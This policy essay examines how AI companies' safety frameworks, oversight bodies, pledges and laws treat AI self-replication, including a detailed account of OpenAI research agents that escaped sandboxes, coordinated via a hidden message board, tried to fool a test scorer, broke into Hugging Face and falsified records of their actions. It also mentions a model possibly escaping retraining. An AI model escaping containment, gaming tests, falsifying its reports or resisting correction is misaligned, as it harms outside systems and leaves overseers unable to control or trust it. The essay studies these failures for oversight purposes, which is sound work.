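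Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Secondary accounts report that it dropped replication. The text of version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, confirms this, since the word "replication" appears only in the changelog entry that explains the October 2024 change.

Two of the four remaining thresholds could still apply to some self-copying. One covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. A model that smuggled its weights out of Anthropic might be committing such sabotage, but the ability to install itself on poorly protected servers would not be enough to reach this threshold.

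The other threshold concerns AI that automates research and development (R&D). Once it is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. This should be a good way to notice a model reading its own weights without permission. It would not help detect an Anthropic model installing an open-weight model on a customer's network while working there.

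### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered self-replication under "model autonomy", one of the risks for which it set levels. The April 2025 version replaced model autonomy with a tracked category for AI self-improvement and moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a new list of research categories. OpenAI studies the abilities on this list but has set no thresholds for them, so the framework does not require any safeguards.

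OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI says it treats some risks as research categories because they need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or because they do no direct harm themselves.

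The measurement argument was reasonable in April 2025, but it is weaker now that researchers have tested much of the replication sequence from beginning to end, not just its component skills.

OpenAI's definition of the research category includes surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, whether or not someone has told the model to do so, but only when the model causes severe harm without using an ability that OpenAI already tracks. The category therefore excludes an agent that spreads by hacking, which belongs under cybersecurity, but includes one that earns money, rents servers and fills them with copies of itself. The framework sets no level at which this latter ability requires safeguards.

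*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against them. A model that was skilled at staying in operation but mediocre at hacking could therefore fail to trigger those safeguards.

### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all 12 published frameworks as they stood that December. Nine use capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR lists autonomous replication among the abilities that only some companies consider.

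| Developer | Closest threshold or test in its framework | Would it catch a model that can copy itself between poorly protected machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Given its weights and a prompt, the model could support itself through cybercrime and make unlimited copies | Only if it could also pay its own way |
| Google DeepMind | The model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough to undermine human control | Only if it were also good at hiding |
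| Meta | The model can break into a fully updated, well-protected company network by itself | No, because the targets are too easy |
| Microsoft | The model can do several days' worth of general work, or most programming, by itself | Probably, but because of its general skill |
| xAI | The model lies in fewer than half of the trials on a test of honesty under pressure | No |

Magic's threshold is the only one in the table that describes replication directly. It is set so high that a model could copy itself across four countries, as one of the Qwen models did, without reaching it.

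Google DeepMind describes its threshold as illustrative and its approach to misaligned models as exploratory. It looks for the ability to deceive overseers, which would make unapproved copies much harder to find. But an agent could add too many instances in full view of its operator without that ability.

xAI's test is the least relevant. It comes under "loss of control", but a model that lied in 45% of trials would pass, and a perfectly honest model might still copy itself to finish a task. xAI planned to add further tests.

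None of the 12 companies is Chinese. This is the largest gap in the comparison, because the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests were Alibaba's Qwen models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 coordinated the spread in Anthropic's tests. METR counts 20 companies that promised to publish a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul or afterwards, so at least eight had not published one by December 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes tests of self-replication, but it comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that cannot bind Alibaba or Z.ai.

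A replication threshold would be especially useful to these developers because they publish their weights. Anthropic can add a safeguard to a closed model after release, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide on safeguards beforehand.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic made the change in 2024 because it considered replication at the original level not dangerous enough to justify ASL-3. Experiments since then partly support this view, because nobody has shown that copies would survive a serious attempt to remove them. This is a good argument for raising the threshold, but not for removing it.

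In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that fixed thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

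The threshold for automated R&D has been just as troublesome. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling here means two years of normal progress in one. If the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled year would bring growth of

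9 × 9 = 81 times.

Specialists still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached this threshold. The company's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

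On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that outsiders cannot check this judgment because some of the forecasts behind it are confidential.

Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for dropping replication from a safety framework. A copy on another machine either answers requests or does not, and Palisade's researchers could count the copies that did. A company would still have to choose how well protected the target machine should be and how often the model must succeed, but it could decide both before testing.

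Anthropic's other main reason is that one company cannot make AI safe by itself. If it paused while its competitors continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

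This is a serious argument when safeguards are burdensome, but the replication checkpoint called only for an update, more testing and an effort to reach ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already put in place for the relevant models in May 2025. The company could have kept the checkpoint, or set a stricter one, without falling behind its competitors.

Other thresholds could in principle make a separate one for replication unnecessary, as OpenAI assumes for hacking in its definition, but they can miss some self-copying agents. Anthropic used a single checkpoint for both replication and automated research. The models that are best at hacking and programming are also likely to be good at copying themselves. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks mostly concern well-defended targets, though, and a self-copying agent can look for neglected ones. An agent like Alice's can also rent a server with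 its user's account, without hacking anything.

It has become harder to argue that the other abilities Anthropic tracks also cover replication. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite also removed the references to cyber operations, which the company had previously listed as an ability to investigate. Only AI research and sabotage remain to cover replication, and a model can copy itself without being exceptional at either.

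### Whether the rules loosened as the ability grew

Critics argue that companies weakened their rules just as their models were approaching them. For replication, the dates fit this account:

| Date | Change in the rules | Evidence on replication at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes it a trigger for ASL-3 | AISI's later measure of the relevant skills gives 5% for 2023 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic makes it a checkpoint | The Fudan team's first report is still two months away |
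| April 2025 | OpenAI makes it a research category | The Fudan team reported the month before that 11 of 32 models could copy themselves |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes the checkpoint | AISI's measure reached 60% in 2025 |

The dates do not show why the companies acted. Anthropic made its first change before there was public evidence of language models copying themselves, and it gave a reason that later tests have not refuted. Any practical effect of that change was also brief, since ASL-3 safeguards took effect seven months later because of other risks. The critics have a stronger case against the later changes, because by then there was good evidence that models could copy themselves, and neither company replaced the old rule with a higher threshold for replication.

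A more innocent explanation for the 2026 removal is that a checkpoint based on tasks of a few hours was no longer much use. Anthropic (2026) reported that February that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could automate even an entry-level researcher's job. The checkpoint had worked as an early warning, but it was a mistake not to add another after it.

The wider dispute about version 3.0 concerns Anthropic's apparent promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic, by dropping this promise, broke commitments that people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but concedes that readers could easily have thought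 it was binding itself. A footnote in version 2.2 did allow weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But few people would consult a footnote when making a career decision, so the complaint seems fair even if Anthropic followed its policy as written.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but later became more favourable. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and now publishes regular risk reports. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy, because a company that must pause or pay for costly safeguards at a threshold has a reason not to admit reaching it. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 fits this, since it came after the company had made the consequences milder. By the same reasoning, a replication threshold should lead to modest safeguards, such as limits on where agents can run, so that developers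 have less reason to deny that a model has reached it.

### Rules addressed to the model

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. Each document describes how the company wants its models to behave, and both companies use their documents in training.

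Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not move its own weights out of the company's control, evade monitoring, or undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models not to treat self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power as goals in themselves.

These rules are better suited to a model that tries to escape than to one that makes too many copies while doing its job. An agent that adds 20 instances to a busy cluster has not moved its weights anywhere new, and it is using the computing power for its task. The Model Spec's more general requirement to stay within the scope the user has agreed to fits this case better, provided the user has mentioned a limit.

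Training a rule into a model is different from enforcing it. In training, a developer adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to behave as its constitution describes, but this tendency may fail in situations the training did not cover. It also varies between models. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.4 refused far more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Enforcement requires someone outside the model to notice a breach and act on it, and a developer may never find out that its model has ignored the constitution.

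Training has an advantage over every rule for companies because an exact copy of a model has the same weights, and so the same trained tendencies, wherever it runs, including on a server that no regulator can find. If the original reliably refuses to copy itself, its copies should refuse too. This protection disappears when the model installs a different model, as Claude did with Qwen, or when somebody retrains an open-weight model to ignore the rule.

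Trained values can also conflict with each other. In the experiment by Greenblatt and others, Claude 3 Opus's training to avoid harm may have given it a reason to escape retraining by taking its own weights. To prevent this, the later constitution gives human oversight priority over the model's other values, but the model may not follow this priority under pressure.

A developer can test whether a model will copy itself, for example by giving it the opportunity and observing what it does. Anthropic plans systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, but warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently in real use. A developer that has trained a model not to copy itself therefore still needs to restrict the model's access to its own weights and to new machines.

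## How companies enforce their own safety rules

Safety tests and access restrictions help only if someone notices when a model gets past the restrictions and has the authority to stop it. AI companies have appointed officers, committees and outside reviewers to do this, and have set up reporting channels. OpenAI's arrangements had an unplanned test in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

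### Who makes the decision

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decided whether a model had reached a threshold. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

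OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff from different teams, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this work and can delay a release. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils review the company's plans when a model comes close to a threshold.

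At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who decide whether to delay a model also run the business that sells it. They can act quickly, but they depend on specialists to tell them when to act. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has enough of these specialists. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

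Both companies also release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Staged release limits how many people can misuse a model before its developer has seen how it behaves in practice. It does not prevent harm that a model causes before any release, such as the harm caused by OpenAI's model.

### When Anthropic broke its own policy

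In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy during the first year:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts.
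- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin in the policy, which was a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and none looks serious by itself. But two of them bear on self-copying. One involved the autonomy tasks, which Anthropic used to test for early signs of replication. The other involved leaving basic techniques out of a test, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

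In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the rule. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the passage about updates and noted in the new policy that it could not yet calculate the margin reliably. These changes may all have been improvements. Anthropic says, for example, that the three extra days produced better tests. But a company that writes, interprets and amends its own rules can return to compliance without changing what it does or getting outside approval.

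Anthropic has since given its employees and the trust a larger role. In March 2026 it published an update to its policy for employees who suspect a breach, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. In April, version 3.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* authorised the trust to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

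This change makes it harder for managers to pick a sympathetic reviewer or avoid review altogether. Anthropic's summary of it does not mention any power to block a model after a bad review, so the trust would have to rely on persuasion or on its slower power to choose directors. Version 3.1, also from April, states that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. However, nobody can use that clause to make managers pause.

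### Staff warnings and outside reviewers at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a procedure for its researchers to report misaligned behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company also disclosed six earlier incidents, one from October 2025.

A reporting channel does little good if nobody acts on the reports. Five people told Reuters that employees' security concerns had reached OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The concerns included overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. OpenAI responds that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems and regularly checks its internal tools.

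In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. This is much more access than most outside testers get. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

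### How the Hugging Face incident unfolded

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran their agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and for many tasks it gave them no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. The agents gained both through an internal service that supplied software packages. They left messages for one another there, using login details that OpenAI had given them, and reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the service.

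The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left their first messages and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop |
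| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
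| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, linked it to Hugging Face and disclosed its role |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the models involved |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

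*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the explanation that the agents were searching for the answers.

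No person directed the attack. Some agents refused to join because they considered it unethical. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. A rule that requires approval for copying would therefore need to specify that the approval comes from a person, and the software would need a way to check that it did.

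### Three missed chances

OpenAI could have intervened at least three times before the break-in. In late May, a team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that some agents had unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, responders investigating an alert also knew about the board but advised against stopping the run. On 5 July, a different alert led OpenAI to shut down and rebuild the service, but the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand what it meant, and they let the tests resume two days later.

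OpenAI had an advisory group and a board committee at the time, but neither could help because the problem had not reached them. Whoever was on call made the decision not to stop the run in June. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI also had a monitoring tool that would probably have worked, but it had not switched the tool on for the cybersecurity tests. The tool, which OpenAI used on many of its training runs, has AI models read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved that version after studying this incident, so it may be worse at catching the next one.

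Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know whose agents they were. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, when its investigators found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced. This was nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after agents first got onto the internet through the shared service.

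OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July but took longer to give a full account. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's brief summary with Hugging Face's detailed one. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigation came out.

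### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, records of what an agent did and how it reasoned. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI also chose the period the reviewers would study and could remove non-public information from their report. Nearly everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the missed warnings in May and June and OpenAI's response to them. Those events matter most for judging whether the company's internal enforcement works, but the evidence about them comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account, which, to its credit, is unflattering.

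The investigators also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but any reviewer who needs a company's permission to enter will face the same pressure.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The examples the researchers noticed were small tests, and they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. An auditor who relies on an agent's own records could have the same problem.

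After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked back and found that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta separately reported that models had escaped their sandboxes in internal testing. The Indian Express notes that both companies, along with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, disclosed incidents months after they happened.

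### Whether the agents copied themselves

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report that the agents copied their weights. The 1,200 agents had found one another among the tens of thousands that OpenAI started for its tests, and were not copies that the agents had made.

The model ran on OpenAI's hardware even while its agents were sending commands to machines elsewhere, so OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting down the model. If an agent had installed a working copy on a Hugging Face server, that copy would have kept running after the original was shut down. The incident does not show that the agents could have done this. They would have had to read their own weights, move a very large amount of data out unnoticed and find a machine with suitable chips.

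Unlike the agents in the laboratory tests of self-copying, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company that had active defences, and nobody had told them to. An agent with a reason to copy itself might need many of the skills they used.

Removing what the agents left behind was also harder than stopping them. On 19 July a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family, but then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. If a company needs more than a week to find every running version of a model on its own network, finding copies on other people's networks will probably take longer.

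### Pauses and faster ways to stop

On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model until the right safeguards were in place. It had concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and its *Preparedness Framework* required the slowdown. This was the first time OpenAI had slowed development because of a capability threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading company had made such a commitment about one of its own models before. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

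On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

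A second pause followed in September. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring caught this, but the system for stopping the model failed. On 25 September OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

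OpenAI has since built a central stop system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Once someone decides to stop a task, Control Room denies permission and the model stops within 35 seconds. The monitor can also trigger a stop without waiting for a person. If Control Room breaks down, no model covered by it can run.

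This is a large improvement on the August rules. Under those rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and staff were expected to pause the work unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, so one could have finished before anyone intervened. Control Room could interrupt a copy in progress if the monitor recognised it, but it could not stop a finished copy on another company's server, because that copy would run on software that has no permission check.

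Anthropic did not pause in August. According to Axios, the company said its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, although it had recently found that its own models had breached outside systems. In November it decided to delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Better security would also make it harder for a model to take the weights. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

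### Pledges that companies share

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, so companies have also made joint promises. Three of these cover most of the leading Western developers.

| Pledge | What companies promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they cannot keep within their own limits | The companies themselves, with some public reporting | Criticism |
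| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and board oversight | The auditor that each company hires | Criticism, and perhaps pressure from the government |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, when a company agrees to use them | Criticism |

Companies that signed the commitments at the Seoul summit were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. At least eight of them had still not done so that December, and the commitments include no penalty for failing to publish. However, some of the companies that did publish might not have done so without a deadline.

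The White House accord has firmer dates. In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six signatories had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are settled, though this is easy to fix. A more lasting weakness is that each company chooses its own auditor. Anthropic's trust can veto the choice of reviewers for risk reports, and a similar arrangement would make these audits more convincing.

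Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories' promise to share alerts is the most useful part for self-copying systems. In July, Hugging Face spent several days dealing with the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. If OpenAI had shared an alert when its agents first got onto the internet, Hugging Face might have known whom to ask. An alert about an escaped copy could likewise help other companies know what to look for.

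None of the three pledges sets a common limit on self-copying. The accord comes closest, because its controls are supposed to keep models from gaining unintended access to other systems. But an agent can also copy itself onto a machine it already has permission to use.

### Whether competition makes self-enforcement unreliable

Competition is likely to make companies interpret their own safety rules loosely when following them becomes expensive. A company that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of greater safety, including rivals that carry on. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model (Fortune, 2025).

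Companies sometimes delay their own work to meet their safety rules. In 2026, OpenAI twice interrupted training, left its largest run on hold and postponed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that postponement. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

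These decisions show that companies sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but they are weaker evidence that self-enforcement is reliable. Both of OpenAI's interruptions came after an escape, when the company was under intense public scrutiny, and both were short and covered research more than sales. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that OpenAI released a new model with a Critical cybersecurity rating four days after suspending training in September. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because, by Amodei's account, no incident forced it. In every case, the company itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

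The companies' leaders do not seem to think voluntary restraint is enough either. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how capable models may become, but left open who would enforce them. Amodei goes further and wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they consider unacceptable.

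## Laws that turn safety frameworks into duties

Amodei proposes letting a regulator block a model, but no US law in force allows this. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union (EU) goes further and requires developers to reduce serious risks whatever their frameworks contain. All of these laws also require companies to report certain incidents to a public authority. However, California's law would not normally require a developer to report that its model had copied itself onto another company's server.

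### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that harm from them could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. These systemic risks include AI acting outside human control, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

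Article 55 takes up less than a page, so independent experts drafted a longer Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and others must show it some other way. Signatories must write a safety framework, define levels of risk in advance, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They choose the levels themselves, but the Commission can find that a framework falls short of the Act.

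California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that the commitments in that framework are legally binding. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

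New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that, among other changes, revenue now determines which developers count as large. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

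Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the Illinois and New York laws as inspired by California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the Illinois law requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which Morrison Foerster calls a first for a US state.

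The thresholds based on training exclude many models that can copy themselves. Researchers commonly estimate the calculations needed for training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an earlier generation of its models, on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used as many for Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four countries, the training took roughly

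6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations.

This is a little over half of the EU's threshold and about 6% of California's. Later stages of training would add to the total, but almost certainly not enough to reach California's threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, but California's legislature would have to change the definition to cover a model below its threshold.

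### Where the laws mention self-replication

The AI Act mentions self-replication only in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles that give the legislators' reasons. Recital 110 lists models copying themselves and models training other models among the possible systemic risks. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that recitals have no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from a law's articles. The European Commission therefore could not fine a company for breaching Recital 110, but it could cite the recital to argue that a risk assessment under Article 55 is incomplete if it ignores self-replication.

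The Code of Practice makes that argument easier. It lists self-replication as one possible source of loss of control, a risk that every signatory has to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025, so they have to consider replication under the Code, although neither company's own framework sets a threshold for it. But the Code doesn't define an unacceptable level of replication ability, so a company could find the ability in its model and decide that it was tolerable.

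SB 53's definitions, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, do not mention self-replication. They include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, but only as a form of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

A separate definition of "critical safety incident" determines what developers must report. It covers four kinds of event:

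- someone or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or exfiltrates them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

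Only deception can count without any harm. Requiring death or injury works badly for self-copying, because an escaped copy is the early warning and any injury would come later, when there might be many more copies to find. The requirement makes sense for a car or a medicine, where an injury is usually the first sign of a problem.

SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition of an incident. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, exfiltration counts if it damages property, even if nobody is injured. That definition helps decide which employees the law protects, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. It does not widen what the company must report.

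New York came close to a better rule. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version before the amendments counted a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. It also listed unauthorised access to weights. A model copying itself unprompted would fit the first description almost exactly, though the state and the developer might have disagreed about whether the copying suggested a risk of critical harm.

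### Reporting a copy that injures nobody

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027, a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue finds that one of its released models has copied its own weights and harness to a server nobody had approved. The developer owns the server, and the copy has caused no injury or damage.

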